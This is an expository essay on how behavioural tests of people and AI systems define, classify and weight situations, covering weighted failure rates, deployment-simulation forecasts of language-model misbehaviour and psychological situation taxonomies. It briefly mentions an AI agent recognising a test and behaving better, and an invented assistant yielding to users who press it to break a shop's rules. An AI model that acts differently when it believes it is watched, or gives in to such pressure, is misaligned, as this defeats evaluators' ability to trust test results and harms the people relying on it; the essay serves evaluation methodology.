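# Defining and sampling situations in behavioural tests of people and AI systems

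## What a behavioural test infers, and why the choice of situations matters

In a behavioural test, someone observes how an agent, either a person or an AI system, behaves in a small number of situations and infers how it behaves in many others. A driving examiner watches a learner for under an hour on the streets around the test centre, but the resulting licence also covers motorways, night driving and snow. A psychologist gives a child a few chances to cheat at a game and draws a conclusion about the child's honesty. An AI company gives a new language model (a program that produces text in response to text) thousands of prepared requests and estimates how often the model will misbehave once millions of people use it.

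The conclusion always covers more than the tester saw. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, describes the safety testing of AI models as an inference of this kind, with three requirements. The test must contain enough observations to tell a real difference from sampling noise. Its inputs must represent those of actual use. Good performance must also extend beyond the particular items in the test, since otherwise a pass may show only that the agent has learned to pass. Kaur regards these as minimum requirements for any empirical claim that runs from a sample to a population, so they apply to the driving examiner too. A longer test reduces the noise, but adding more inputs of the same kind does not make an unrepresentative test representative.

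### The basic terms

A *situation* is the set of circumstances in which a tester observes one piece of behaviour on one occasion, such as a particular learner driver at a particular roundabout on Tuesday morning. For a language model, it might be one conversation up to the point where the model has to reply, plus the tools and instructions it has at that moment. Rauthmann, Sherman and Funder (2015) complain in *Principles of Situation Research* that psychology still lacks a consensus on what a situation is and how to measure one.

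Strictly speaking, no situation happens twice, so a tester can only compute a failure rate over a set of situations. A *situation type* is a set of situations that the tester treats as the same for the test, such as "roundabouts in light traffic". Rauthmann and colleagues call such sets classes, and allow researchers to group situations by shared physical elements, such as being in a workplace, or by shared psychological qualities, such as the person having a duty to carry out.

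A *trait* is a lasting disposition to behave in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) uses temperance to illustrate two forms of evidence for a trait. Someone who eats moderately at restaurants month after month shows *stability*, which is similar behaviour each time the same type of situation recurs. If she is also moderate at home, in airports, with friends, alone, and in her drinking, she shows *cross-situational consistency*, which is similar behaviour across different types of situation. A *global trait* appears across widely different situations relevant to it, while a *local trait* appears only in one narrow type, such as eating at home. Repeated observations in one type of situation can establish stability without showing how she behaves in other types.

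People can keep the same ranking on a behaviour even when the amount of it changes with the setting. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from a personality textbook, points out that almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at the motor-vehicle office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue. Predicting how much someone will talk next month therefore requires knowing something about the person and how the month divides between parties and queues. The chapter adds that a person's average over many occasions is easier to predict than any single act, because variations around the average tend to cancel out. However, that average must cover the situations the person actually meets. An average taken only at parties would be stable, but too high for a month that also includes queues.

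The *target population* of a test is the full set of situations its conclusion is meant to cover. For the driving test, this is all the driving that the licence permits. The *sampling frame* is the list or source from which the tester draws situations, here the routes near the test centre. Driving in snow is in the target population but, in most places and months, not in the frame. For an AI system, the target population is usually *deployment*, the ordinary use of the system after release.

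Even carefully built sampling frames fall short of their target populations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a newer model answer real conversations from OpenAI's ChatGPT to forecast how it would behave in use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, employees, temporary chats, the coding product Codex, programs that reach the model through its API, and every conversation with a file attached. They say their estimates best represent the conversations that remain after this filtering. If the model fails mainly when it reads attached files, sampling more conversations from the same frame will not reveal this.

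### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Suppose a tester has divided the target population into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The overall rate of some behaviour is then

R = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

where wₖ is the share of type k in the target population and pₖ is the rate of the behaviour within that type. The shares add up to 1. This is bookkeeping and not a theory of behaviour: it holds for any agent and any such division into types. If a tester's R is wrong, the fault lies in what the tester put into the formula.

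Take an invented AI assistant that answers customers' messages for a shop. Its use falls into three types:

| Situation type | Share of use (w) | Failure rate (p) | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions about an order | 90% | 1% | 0.90 points |
| Messages with missing or contradictory details | 9% | 5% | 0.45 points |
| Messages pressing the assistant to break the shop's rules | 1% | 40% | 0.40 points |
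| All use | 100% | | 1.75% |

Out of 10,000 messages, the assistant fails on 90 routine ones, 45 unclear ones and 40 pressing ones, a total of 175, or 1.75%. If the tester instead writes 100 scenarios of each type, the assistant will fail about 46 of the 300, or 15.3%. The measured rate for each type is correct, but the overall rate is nearly nine times the true one.

Public health has dealt with this problem since 1841, as Curtin and Klein explain in *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, using two hypothetical towns of equal size. The yearly death rates per 1,000 people under 35, in middle age and over 65 are 20, 40 and 60 in town A, and 30, 50 and 70 in town B. B's rate is higher in every age group, yet A has the higher overall rate, 50 against 40, because 60% of its people are over 65, compared with 10% of B's. Applying one standard age mix to both towns gives 42 for A and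 52 for B, which matches the order within each age group. The same reversal may occur when two AI companies publish failure rates from differently composed test sets.

Equal weighting sometimes does no harm when everyone uses the same test and only the comparison matters. Curtin and Klein say that an adjusted rate is artificial, good for comparisons and useless as an absolute measure. But they also warn against using a single adjusted figure where the choice of standard mix changes the comparison, which it easily can. A second shop assistant with failure rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, for example, would fail 9% of the time on the equal-weight test, against the first assistant's 15.3%, and look much better. In actual use it would fail on 2.45% of messages, against 1.75% for the first, because it is worse at the routine questions that make up nearly all the work.

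Testers can have good reasons to give rare situations extra weight. A broken rule, for example, may harm the shop far more than a muddled delivery date. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes essentially the same weighted formula for AI agents that use tools, and distinguishes two uses for it. Weights that match deployment give an estimate of average behaviour in deployment, while extra weight on high-consequence scenarios gives an assessment of risk. Both are useful, but a reader who mistakes the risk assessment for an estimate of average behaviour will be misled.

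### Wrong weights, wrong rates, wrong types

Equal weighting is one way to get the weights wrong, and selective picking is another. Many AI test sets consist of requests picked because they were difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this as a selection bias that makes the results less informative about how often a behaviour occurs across the full range of use. Leaving a type out errs in the other direction, by setting its weight to zero. A test of the shop assistant without any pressing messages would give a failure rate of 1.36% and miss 40 of every 175 failures.

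Weights also go out of date. If pressing messages grew from 1% of use to 5%, and routine ones fell by the same amount, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.75% to 3.31% even if the assistant did not change. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the related point that, in tests of open-ended conversation, writing down a probability distribution over inputs does not establish that future inputs will follow it. Each wₖ is a factual claim that needs evidence.

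The same work notes that a test can also fail to carry over because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The formula's rates within each type are then wrong. A rate can be wrong because the tester has too few observations, because the test environment differs from the real one, or because the agent recognises the test and behaves better. The effect on R depends on the type's weight, so a small error in a common type can change R more than a large error in a rare one. If the tester measures 0.5% instead of 1% on routine questions, R falls to 1.30%. If the tester measures 20% instead of 40% on pressing messages, R falls only to 1.55%.

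Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on which of these errors is larger in practice. They had GPT-5.4 generate new answers to conversations that people had really had with it, and compared them with its original answers. The mix of conversations was identical, so any gap had to come from the test environment. To isolate the effect of a change in the mix, they compared GPT-5.4's answers to its own users' conversations with its answers to those of an earlier model, GPT-5.2. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. In the worst case, they had forecast a misbehaviour at 1.7 per 100,000 turns and it occurred at 35.2, a factor of about 21. They estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

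This finding is real but narrow. It concerns successive models of one product, whose users probably did not change their habits much between releases. The researchers also measured the true rates on the same filtered traffic they used to make the forecasts, so the comparison cannot reveal any error caused by the conversations they left out.

Wrong types are harder to notice because every number in the table can look plausible. Suppose the shop's tester groups unclear and pressing messages together as "difficult messages" and correctly finds that they make up 10% of use. Their true combined failure rate is 8.5%. A tester who writes half the difficult scenarios of each kind will measure a failure rate of 22.5% and get an R of 3.15%. A tester who thinks only of unclear messages will measure 5% and get an R of 1.4%. Both have the right weight for the type and have counted failures correctly.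 Sampling the two kinds of message in the proportions in which they occur would bring R back to 1.75%, but 8.5% would still describe neither kind, and a manager who relied on it would badly underestimate the failure rate for pressing messages.

These errors can also offset one another. A tester who overweights the pressing messages and tests them in a gentle form may arrive at 1.75% by chance, but the errors will stop cancelling out when the mix of customers changes. Agreement between the forecast and observed totals is therefore weaker evidence for a test than agreement on each type of message.

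### A short history, and the order of work

Researchers have run into this problem several times, mostly without AI in mind. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty of schoolchildren in a project that Biola University's *Hugh Hartshorne* dates to 1924–1929. Its first results appeared as *Studies in Deceit* (1928). In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample situations as well as people. In 1968 Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* set off a long dispute among psychologists over whether behaviour is consistent enough to support talk of traits. The philosophers John Doris, from 1998, and Gilbert Harman, from 1999, used the same evidence to argue against theories of virtue. People who test AI systems now face the same question, but they can test an agent in far more situations, and far faster, than Hartshorne and May could test schoolchildren.

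Anyone who designs or judges a behavioural test must first decide what counts as one situation, how to classify situations into types, and how finely to divide them. The tester can then sample situations, though failures too rare to turn up in an ordinary sample need separate methods. The tester can use the results to measure whether behaviour in one type of situation predicts behaviour in another, and ask whether that justifies any conclusion about character. If the agent is an AI system, the tester must also find out how language models react when the situation changes, and compare the test scenarios with the situations the system meets in deployment.

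## Deciding what counts as one situation

Before counting how often someone cheats, a tester has to decide what counts as one opportunity to cheat. Suppose a student is alone in a classroom with a half-finished maths test, and the answer key is on the next desk. The tester could describe this scene by listing what is in the room, by saying what it means to the student, or by putting it in a category such as "unsupervised tests". The choice of description can affect whether tomorrow's scene counts as the same situation.

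### Cues, characteristics and classes

Rauthmann and colleagues name the three kinds of description separately because psychologists had long used words like "feature" for more than one of them. *Cues* are elements of the situation that an observer can record without asking what they mean to anyone. They cover who is present, which objects are around, what is happening, where, and when. In the classroom, the cues are one twelve-year-old, a test paper, a pencil, a printed sheet of answers a metre away, and no adult in the room since 10.20 on a Tuesday.

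*Characteristics* are the psychological meanings that people find in the cues. Most people would say that the student has a duty to work alone, that the test demands thought, and that there is a chance to deceive someone. Characteristics vary in degree, so a researcher can ask raters to score them, for example on the eight DIAMONDS dimensions. *Classes* are types of situation. The classroom scene fits under "tests", "unsupervised work" and "opportunities to cheat", and the scene itself does not determine which of these a tester should use.

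Halevy, Kreps and De Dreu (2019), in *Psychological situations illuminate the meaning of human behavior*, treat cues, characteristics and classes as stages in making sense of one's surroundings. People take in cues, notice characteristics (usually expressed as adjectives, such as "tense") and arrive at a class (usually a noun, such as "negotiation"). They cite an experiment in which people inferred more conflict when they saw someone with crossed arms. The same cues can suggest different characteristics, though. A student who believes the teacher left the answer key out for self-marking sees no chance to deceive anyone, while another student looking at the same key might.

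Rauthmann and colleagues want research to focus on characteristics. They argue that a list of cues has no psychological meaning by itself and that a class discards too much: "a work situation" leaves open whether the work is difficult and whether colleagues can be trusted. This is sensible advice for describing situations that have already happened, but a test designer cannot set characteristics directly. The designer can only arrange cues and then check how people interpret them.

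### Three principles, and an objection in favour of cues

Rauthmann and colleagues base their account on three principles. They treat these as working assumptions that nobody can test directly, although some of their consequences are testable. According to the *Processing Principle*, a situation matters psychologically only if at least one person processes it, consciously or not. Conditions on the surface of Venus are therefore not a psychological situation, because nobody is there.

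In practice, the principle is aimed at experimenters who assume that a set-up worked. In Cyberball, a computer game of catch, the other players can stop throwing the ball to the participant. Researchers often call this "social exclusion" without checking whether participants felt excluded. In *The Roles of Time and Change in Situations*, a commentary published with the principles, Mroczek and Condon add that almost every Cyberball study has used undergraduates. Older adults, who are surer of their friends, might not mind being left out of the game. That is a conjecture, but if it is right, the same cues create a different psychological situation for a 50-year-old than for a 20-year-old.

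The *Reality Principle* divides any experience of a situation into three layers. The physical layer consists of the cues, such as the distance from the student to the answer key. The consensual layer is what most people in the same culture would agree on, such as that copying is against the rules. The idiosyncratic layer is the agent's own view where it differs from the consensus, such as the student's belief that the test does not count. Experimenters usually treat these differences as error, but Rauthmann and colleagues want to study them because they vary with personality.

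The *Circularity Principle* requires researchers to keep the situation separate from the agent's reactions to it. Schönbrodt and Hagemeyer, in *The Value of Past and Present Cues*, accept this principle and the Processing Principle in theory, but argue that the two conflict in practice. Suppose the empty room makes the student uneasy without her being aware of it. She cannot report the unease, so a researcher can only infer it from her reactions, perhaps from how long she hesitates. But then the researcher is using her reactions to define the situation, which the Circularity Principle forbids. Schönbrodt and Hagemeyer conclude that the current framework covers only perceptions that people can report, and that research on unconscious influences has to rely on cues.

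This objection seems correct, and it matters more for testing than for describing daily life. A tester often has no trustworthy report from the agent, and the cues are recorded before the agent acts.

### Same place, same meaning or same reward

To repeat a test, or to estimate how often its situations come up in ordinary life, a tester needs a rule for deciding when two occasions count as the same situation.

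One rule divides situations by place and routine. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Roger Barker twice recorded the behaviour of a whole town over a year. He found that much of it fell into regular patterns tied to particular times and places, such as church services, staff meetings and waiting at bus stops, which he called *behaviour settings*. A setting can continue when the people in it change, as when a new assistant takes over the till in a shop. Observers can agree on when a setting begins and ends, and they can count settings, so settings are useful for estimating how much of life each type takes up.

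*Situation Change* (Rauthmann and Sherman, 2016) describes a case that this rule handles badly. A man walks home from the gym, thinking the whole way about what to cook. He passes through three places (gym, street and home), but to him it is all one situation, planning dinner. Barker's settings also have a less obvious problem, which is that part of what makes something a church service is that people there behave as people do at church services. A researcher who then reports that behaviour is uniform within settings has partly built that result into the definition. This is only loosely circular, because the definition depends on what people generally do in a setting and leaves open what any one person will do.

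The second rule distinguishes situations by construal, which is how the agent understands them. Halevy and colleagues define a psychological situation as the subjective meaning that someone attaches to what their senses take in. When a baby cries, one person may not notice, another may feel sympathy and a third may be annoyed. On their view, these three people are in different situations, which would explain why they act differently. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan used construal to question what Hartshorne and May's honesty tests had shown.

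Applied strictly, though, this rule prevents testers from comparing people. If every student interprets the answer key a little differently, no two students ever take the same test, and nobody can say which of them is more honest. Halevy and colleagues avoid this extreme by pointing out that reality limits how people can interpret their circumstances, and that groups often reach a shared interpretation. But then the shared interpretation identifies the situation, and testers can measure each person's own interpretation within it.

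A third rule groups occasions by what the surroundings make it possible to do or gain, whether or not anyone notices. Psychologists call such a possibility an *affordance*. The answer key, for example, makes a better mark possible. This rule separates a test that counts towards a final grade from a practice test in the same room, even though the two look alike. It can also group occasions that look very different, such as an answer key on a desk and an unlocked till in an empty shop.

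Defining a situation by the rewards it offers works poorly for a student who already knows all the answers. The answer key could improve her mark only in theory, so leaving it alone is hardly evidence of honesty. We could instead define the situation by the rewards she wants, but those wants are part of her rather than the room. Rauthmann and colleagues make this complaint about several researchers who define situations through people's motives, including Yang, Read and Miller (2006).

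A tester can define types of situation in advance by place or available reward, because both are known before the agent acts. Construal, or how the agent interprets the situation, usually has to be learned from the agent, often afterwards, so it is safer to measure it as a possible explanation of what happened.

### How a definition can guarantee consistency

The worst mistake is to define the situation by the agent's response. A hypothetical student, Mia, has an answer key within reach during ten tests and copies from it in four.

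1. The tester sees that Mia copied in some tests and not in others, which looks inconsistent.
2. To explain this, the tester supposes that four of the tests were tempting and six were not.
3. The tester's only evidence that a test was tempting is that Mia copied.
4. The tester reports that Mia cheats in every tempting situation and in no other, and so behaves with perfect consistency.

Any record would lead to the same report. If Mia had tossed a coin before each test to decide whether to copy, she would still have copied in 100% of the "tempting" tests and 0% of the rest. The finding also can't predict the eleventh test, since nobody can tell whether it is tempting until she has either copied or not. Labelling the tests this way supports the opposite theory equally well, because someone who believes that behaviour depends on circumstances and not on traits can say that the situation explained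 all ten results.

Rauthmann and colleagues compare this to a classic criticism of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. He defined reinforcement as whatever makes the preceding behaviour more frequent, so the claim that reinforcement increases behaviour is true by definition.

Less blatant versions are common. A researcher may count the agent's mood or current activity as part of the situation, or define the situation by an effect it is supposed to produce. Relying on the agent's own description is riskier than it looks. If Mia says afterwards which tests tempted her, she may be inferring the temptation from her memory of copying. Her answer also mixes the situation she was in with her interpretation of it, which Rauthmann and colleagues want to keep separate.

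The same error can occur with software. In the earlier example of a shop's AI assistant, users pressed it to break the rules in 100 of every 10,000 messages, and it gave in to 40. Suppose the tester reads the logs and labels a message "pressing" only where the assistant gave in. The tester will find 40 pressing messages with a failure rate of 100%, and will label the other 60 as something else. The overall failure rate remains 1.75%, so the total does not reveal the error. But the tester cannot label next month's messages this way until the assistant has answered them.

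### Separate raters

As a remedy, Rauthmann and colleagues propose getting ratings of every situation from at least two sources. They distinguish people in the situation who are affected by it (*in situ*), bystanders who witness it (*juxta situm*), and outsiders who know it only from a description, photograph or video (*ex situ*). For Mia, several strangers could read a neutral account of each test, covering who was there, where the key lay and what the mark counted for, and rate how tempting it was to copy. The account must leave out what she did. If she then copies mostly in the tests that the strangers found tempting, the tester has learned something, because the result could have been different.

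When several people rate the same situations, a researcher can also split each rating into parts. Suppose Mia and another student, Leo, rate from 1 to 9 how strictly one has to work alone:

| | Exam | Homework | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Leo | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Mia's 9 for the exam is made up of 5 + 1 + 2 + 1. The overall average is 5. Mia's average is 1 point above the overall average, and the exam's average across the two raters is 2 points above it. The remaining point is her particular view of this exam. In the Reality Principle's terms, the 2 belongs to the consensual layer and the final 1 to the idiosyncratic layer. With only one rating per cell, however, that final point could be error, so the researcher needs repeated ratings or several questions about the same characteristic to tell the two apart.

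This calculation is impossible when each person meets different situations in daily life. Researchers then use outsiders' ratings in place of the consensus, and estimate the personal view by statistically removing from the person's own ratings whatever they share with the outsiders' ratings.

Blackie and Jayawickreme, in *The Example of Adverse Life Experiences as Unique Situations*, find the demand for a second rater too rigid. They study how people change after trauma, and a study that follows people through daily life for years usually has only the participants' own accounts. They also cite work by Rauthmann and his colleagues in which most of the variation in ratings came from the situations and little from individual perception, which would mean that using a single rater loses little information.

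The practical complaint is fair. The statistical one is weaker, because Blackie and Jayawickreme also argue that adverse events differ from everyday situations, and raters who agree about everyday situations may not agree about bereavement or chronic illness. Another commentary, whose abstract appears in *Open Peer Commentary and Authors' Response* (2015), usefully proposes that researchers report how well their raters agree, as trait researchers report the internal consistency of their questionnaires. A study with one rater per situation cannot measure agreement, but adding a second rater for even a sample of the situations would give a rough estimate.

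Separate raters see only what the describer included, and a video may show them the behaviour they are not supposed to know about. They can agree with one another and still miss the fact that mattered, for example that a classmate had told Mia the key was a trap. They also cannot detect what she perceived unconsciously, so Schönbrodt and Hagemeyer's objection still applies. Using separate raters removes the circularity between situation and response, but they supply only the consensual meaning of the situation. If the agent saw it differently, the tester still has to find that out from the agent.

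### Where one situation ends and the next begins

Schönbrodt and Hagemeyer point out that a person has clear limits in time and space, whereas the start and end of a situation are ambiguous. They write about the "environment" instead of the "situation". Rauthmann and Sherman use "situation" for short stretches, such as being greeted by friends or getting a drink, which together make up a longer *episode* such as a party. The number of changes then depends on whether the researcher tracks cues or classes. A researcher who tracks cues counts a new situation whenever something relevant appears or disappears, while one who tracks classes counts a new situation only when the whole scene moves into another category.

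To find out whether people agree on the boundaries between situations, Rauthmann and Sherman had one man wear a small video camera on his shirt for a little over an hour after waking. Nine research assistants watched the recording independently and marked each point where they thought the situation changed. Some marked many more changes than others, but the marks clustered, and from the clusters the researchers identified about ten situations: taking his dogs out, watching them come back in, feeding them, driving, stopping for coffee, driving again, walking into his office, sitting there, walking to a class and being in class.

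The researchers then checked these boundaries by cutting two 30-second clips from each of the ten situations. Two groups of four assistants each watched one clip per situation and rated its characteristics. Ratings of clips from the same situation correlated at 0.35 on average, compared with 0.22 for clips from different situations, a small difference in the expected direction. The data cover only one man's morning, and Rauthmann and Sherman call them preliminary. They show the agreement about boundaries in a chart but give no statistic. Nearly all of the nine boundaries also coincide with a change of place or activity, so the study provides little evidence about changes that occur only in someone's mind.

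In a follow-up, 60 students wore cameras for 24 hours and recorded about 30 seconds of each new situation, deciding for themselves what counted as new. They recorded an average of 9.6 situations each, ranging from 1 to 27. Outsiders had found about that many in one hour of one man's day. The comparison is rough, since the students slept for part of the time and recording took effort. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the count depends heavily on who divides the time into situations and what instructions they have.

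*The Situation of Situation Research*, a later review, lists the question of what situations are among those that research has answered. That seems optimistic when it comes to deciding where a situation begins and ends. Mroczek and Condon describe a parent's diagnosis of lung cancer after 50 years of smoking. One could divide what followed into appointments and family conversations, each with a start and an end, but much of its meaning lay in having to go through them all in close succession. They note that real situations can last a long time and merge into one another, while an experiment cuts them to fit a time slot.

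A tester has to decide where one situation ends and the next begins, and the choice affects the result. Suppose Mia copies 5 of 20 answers in one sitting. She has cheated in 25% of situations if each question counts as a situation, and in 100% if the whole sitting counts as one. Counting each question separately also exaggerates the evidence, because a student who has picked up the answer key for question 3 still has it for question 4. The same choice arises in tests of language models. The OpenAI forecasts described earlier were for misbehaviour per 100,000 turns, and rates per conversation would be different, since one conversation can contain several bad turns.

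## Building a statistical classification of situations

After deciding where each situation begins and ends, a tester sorts the situations into types. The shop's tester did this by judgement, dividing messages into routine, unclear and pressing ones. Personality psychologists usually prefer to use ratings. They ask people to rate many situations on many qualities, look for qualities whose ratings rise and fall together, and treat each group of qualities as one dimension on which situations differ. They borrowed the method from research on traits, where it produced the *Big Five*: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

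### Collecting descriptions and ratings

The procedure starts with a list of statements that might describe a situation, and no later step can recover a quality that the list leaves out. One such list is the Riverside Situational Q-Sort (RSQ), which Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010) used in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency* to compare situations from students' daily lives. Wagerman and Funder designed the RSQ by taking a questionnaire of 100 descriptions of people and writing statements about situations that might bring out each tendency. For example, the item on talkativeness became "Talking is permitted, invited, or conventionally expected." The 2010 study used 81 statements, and a later version had 89.

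Other researchers start from ordinary language, on the theory that people have words for the differences that matter to them. Sherman (2011), in *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior*, describes an earlier attempt that started with 1,039 words that fit phrases such as "that was a ___ situation" and ended with four dimensions. A third option is to ask people directly what affects their behaviour. Saucier, BelBahar and Fernandez (2007) did this because a catalogue based on published research would reflect whatever social psychologists happened to be studying. They concede that laypeople have biases too, but suggest that laypeople's answers probably cover a wider range.

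Next, people rate real situations on the list. In the RSQ they sort the 81 statements into nine piles, from least to most characteristic of the situation. The piles must hold 3, 6, 10, 14, 15, 14, 10, 6 and 3 statements, in that order, so no rater can call everything "very characteristic". Most other questionnaires let people score each statement separately, for example from 1 to 7.

The choice of situations matters as much as the choice of words. A statement about threats cannot correlate with anything if nobody in the sample was threatened. Some researchers ask people what they were doing at a set time yesterday, and others use *experience sampling*, prompting people during the day and asking about that moment. Both work better than asking for "a situation you remember", which would bring in too many memorable events, such as weddings and car crashes.

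### Factor analysis

Suppose 200 people rate a situation from yesterday on four statements: "a job has to be done", "details matter", "it is enjoyable" and "it is playful". In these invented data, the two statements about work correlate at 0.72, as do the two about fun, while every pairing of work with fun has a correlation of 0. (A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other with a straight line.)

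*Factor analysis* explains these six correlations with a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors. It treats each rating as a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder peculiar to that statement. The weights are called *loadings*. If there are two factors, uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between statements i and j should be

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ₁λⱼ₁ + λᵢ₂λⱼ₂

where λᵢ₁ is the loading of statement i on factor 1. In the example, both work statements could load 0.85 on factor 1 and 0 on factor 2, and both fun statements the other way round. The formula then gives 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 within each pair and 0 between pairs, as in the data. The researcher looks at which statements load on which factor and names the factors "duty" and "fun". The names are the researcher's own contribution.

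Other loadings fit these correlations equally well. For example, the work statements could load 0.6 on both factors, and the fun statements 0.6 on factor 1 and −0.6 on factor 2. The formula then gives correlations of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 within pairs and 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 between them. Now all four statements share factor 1, which might be something like "how much is going on", and factor 2 runs from fun to work. We cannot tell from the correlations which description is right. Moving from one to the other is called *rotation*, and researchers normally rotate until each statement loads heavily on as few factors as possible, because such factors are easier to name. They may also let the factors correlate, which makes the formula longer.

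Choosing the number of factors also takes judgement. Each extra factor accounts for some of the remaining variation, but usually less than the one before. Sherman and colleagues used principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, on 810 situations that students had described. They swapped the rows and columns of the usual table to look for groups of similar situations. The first component accounted for 47% of the variation, the second for 15%, and the third to eighth for 6%, 4%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 1%. They examined every solution from one component to eight and chose seven, which together covered 77%, because that solution was the clearest, though someone else could reasonably have stopped at four.

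The first component is so large partly because almost all the situations share some features. In students' ordinary lives, usually nobody is being threatened or sabotaged, so statements about threats and sabotage repeatedly end up in the bottom piles. Two of these situations picked at random had a correlation of 0.45 in the ratings the analysis used.

After choosing the number of factors, a researcher should test the structure on new people and new situations. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, the researcher states beforehand which statements belong to which factor, then checks whether the new correlations fit. This is a stricter test than repeating the original analysis and finding factors that one can give the same names.

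### Dimensions and categories

Factor analysis of this kind gives every situation a score on each dimension. An exam can score high on duty and moderate on threat without belonging to any particular type. *Cluster analysis* instead sorts situations into types. A common version starts with each situation in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left. The researcher then chooses which stage of the merging to use as the classification.

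Yang, Read and Miller, in *A taxonomy of situations from Chinese idioms* (2006), classified situations using Chinese idioms because many of them name a whole situation, such as "catching up from behind". Native speakers of Chinese and of English each sorted one of two lists of idioms in their own language, and the researchers applied cluster analysis to the results. The two groups largely agreed on the main distinctions, which concerned what was happening to a person's goals. They agreed more when they sorted the same list than when they sorted different ones, so any such classification depends partly on the list used.

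A tester who wants the overall rate of a behaviour needs types of situation, because the weighted sum multiplies the rate in each type by that type's share of the target population. A dimension must be divided into ranges before it can provide such shares. The seven components that Sherman and colleagues found can serve as types if each situation is assigned to the component it loads on most. Classified this way, 36% of the students' situations were social, 19% were schoolwork in class, 14% were schoolwork at home or alone, 13% were recreation, 11% were getting ready for something, 4% were paid work and 3% were unpleasant.

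Those shares describe undergraduates at one Californian university at 10 a.m., 2 p.m., 5 p.m. and 9 p.m. Students who had been asleep at the set time described what they did just before or after, which may be why so many were getting ready for something. Sherman and colleagues offered the types only as an illustration.

### Four classifications compared

In *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS* (2014), Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues factor-analysed RSQ ratings from several countries and found eight dimensions, whose initials spell DIAMONDS. They reported that raters largely agreed on the scores, and that the scores were related to cues in the situation and predicted a wide range of behaviour. Parrigon and colleagues (2017) built the CAPTION taxonomy from English adjectives. According to *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies* (2024), the adjectives came from the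 subtitles of American films.

*The situation six* (Oreg, Edwards and Rauthmann, 2020) derived six dimensions of situations from Hebrew adjectives, using experience sampling with a closely representative sample of Hebrew-speaking Israelis. Three further studies confirmed the dimensions with English adjectives and American participants. *An Exploration of Subjective Situation Dimensions Associated With Situation-Specific Behavior* (Griffo and Colvin, 2019) reports participants' ratings of situations they had listed themselves and of laboratory situations in which researchers assessed behaviour objectively.

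| Classification | Starting material | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| DIAMONDS | Statements based on a personality questionnaire | Duty, Intellect, Adversity, Mating, pOsitivity, Negativity, Deception, Sociality |
| CAPTION | English adjectives | Complexity, Adversity, Positive valence, Typicality, Importance, humOr, Negative valence |
| Situation Six | Hebrew adjectives | Negativity, Positivity, Familiarity, Demandingness, Oddness, Straightforwardness |
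| Griffo and Colvin | Listed and laboratory situations | Positive affect/affiliation, negative affect, achievement, dominance/aggression, situation strength |

At least three more classifications exist. One uses German adjectives. The other two start from theories, one about evolution and one about how people depend on each other. Together the seven classifications have 43 dimensions.

All four classifications in the table separate pleasant from unpleasant situations, and all have a dimension close to "there is work to do". Their differences are mostly what one would expect from their starting materials. People often describe situations with words such as "typical" or "usual", so both classifications built from adjectives have a dimension for how familiar a situation is. DIAMONDS, which is based on RSQ statements written to bring out personality, has no such dimension. It does have one for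 romance, which neither adjective list produced.

Dimension names are a poor guide to how far DIAMONDS and CAPTION overlap. Adversity in DIAMONDS means that someone faces a threat, such as criticism or conflict. In CAPTION it means that the situation is exhausting and stressful, while threats belong under Negative valence. *The description of situations* (Rauthmann and Sherman, 2018) therefore compared the two classifications by correlating their scores. The five shared domains were threat, stress, tasks, mental processing and fun. A later factor analysis of both sets together added sociality and typicality.

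*The Situation of Situation Research* goes further and arranges all seven classifications under a "Replicable Six", which consists of the same five domains plus mundaneness. The review calls this arrangement speculative, and the name is premature because no study has had the same people use all seven classifications. To fill some of the gaps, the review assumed that if A correlates with B and B with C, then A and C should also correlate to some extent. That doesn't necessarily follow, because if both known correlations are 0.6, the third can lie anywhere between −0.28 and 1.

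It also points out that the first five domains resemble the Big Five traits, perhaps because people judge situations much as they judge each other. A simpler explanation for DIAMONDS is that its statements came from a personality questionnaire, but that wouldn't account for a similar pattern in the adjective-based classifications.

### How similar are two situations?

With scores on several dimensions, we can calculate how alike two situations are. Here are invented scores, from 1 to 7, for three situations in a student's week:

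| | Weekly quiz | Final exam | Quiet lunch with a classmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Intellect | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Adversity | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Mating | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| pOsitivity | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Negativity | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Deception | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sociality | 2 | 1 | 4 |

One measure is the correlation between two columns, which compares their patterns of highs and lows. It is 0.98 between the quiz and the exam, and −0.45 between the quiz and the lunch. By this measure, the quiz is almost the same situation as the exam and very different from the lunch.

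The other measure is distance. We subtract one column from the other, square the eight differences, add them up and take the square root. For the quiz and the exam, the squares add up to 28, which gives a distance of 5.3. For the quiz and the lunch, they add up to 16, which gives a distance of 4.0, so the quiz is now closer to the lunch than to the exam.

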